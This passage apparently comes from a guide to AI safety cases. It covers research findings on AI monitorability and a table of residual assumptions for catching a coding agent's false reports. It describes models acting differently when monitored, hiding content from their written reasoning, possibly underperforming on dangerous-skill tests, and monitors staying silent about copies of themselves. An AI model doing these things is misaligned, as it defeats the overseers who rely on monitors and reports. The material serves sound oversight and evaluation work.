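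The FAR.AI team thinks that, without a reliable lie detector, high confidence would require testing an AI in every dangerous situation it might meet and ruling out that it knows it is being tested. Nobody has a dependable way to rule that out.

On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help monitors catch AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

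*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story from 凤凰网, describes several of the findings. Models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier could manage only problems that would take the student six minutes.

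The last result weakens one workaround that Smith and colleagues discuss. In 2025 they could say that models needed written reasoning for complicated deception, so researchers could label the deception by reading that reasoning. Those labels become less reliable as models can work out more without writing it down.

Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that monitors that can read the reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only actions, and that the leading models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. It also warns that this may not hold if developers change how they train models. A measurable claim should therefore name the model versions it covers, and lapse when the developer replaces or retrains one.

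### Writing down the doubts

A safety case brings the test results together in one argument. It should also record the reasons to doubt each step, which safety engineers sometimes call *defeaters*. It can mark each doubt as answered with evidence, reduced or accepted. An accepted doubt becomes a *residual assumption*, which the argument needs but nobody has established.

Part of the record for the claim about safety tests might look like this:

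| Step | Evidence | Residual assumption | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports leave a trace | Every planted case differed from its honest twin in the test log | The agent can't write to the log | Any change to the agent's permissions |
| Monitors recognise them | No misses in 300 cases of each kind | Real false reports resemble the planted ones | One real false report that the monitors missed |
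| Monitors don't all fail together | All 300 cases caught with any one monitor switched off | The agent doesn't know of a shared blind spot | Two monitors moving to the same underlying model |
| Monitors report what they find | No drop in reports when the agent was a copy of the monitor | No other incentive makes them stay silent | A new reward in the monitors' training |
| Staff act in time | 59 of 59 drills finished within the limit | A real incident is no harder than a drill | A cut in night staff |

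Reviewers can apply the premise-negation check to the third column by assuming that one entry is false, keeping the rest, and working out what a competent deceiver could then do. For instance, if the real cases don't resemble the planted ones, the 300 successes are almost no evidence of success on real cases.

Some assumptions are easy to leave out because they look like background facts, such as that a model was trying when it did badly on a test of a dangerous skill. Mahran also notes that a pass looks the same whether or not the evaluator was capable enough for the task. The safety case should therefore include reasons to trust the evaluator.

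Griffin and colleagues say that a measured miss rate needs a separate argument that the planted cases are informative about real use. They describe making a convincing one as an open problem. Anyone writing a safety case who can't make that argument should say so next to the miss rate, where the person deciding whether to use the AI will see it.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, so a long list of residual assumptions is normal. The person who approves the system has to decide what it may do while those assumptions remain. If nobody can show that naturally occurring false reports resemble the planted ones, the company can still use the coding agent on software that is easy to roll back, and have a person rerun the safety tests before anything goes into an aircraft.
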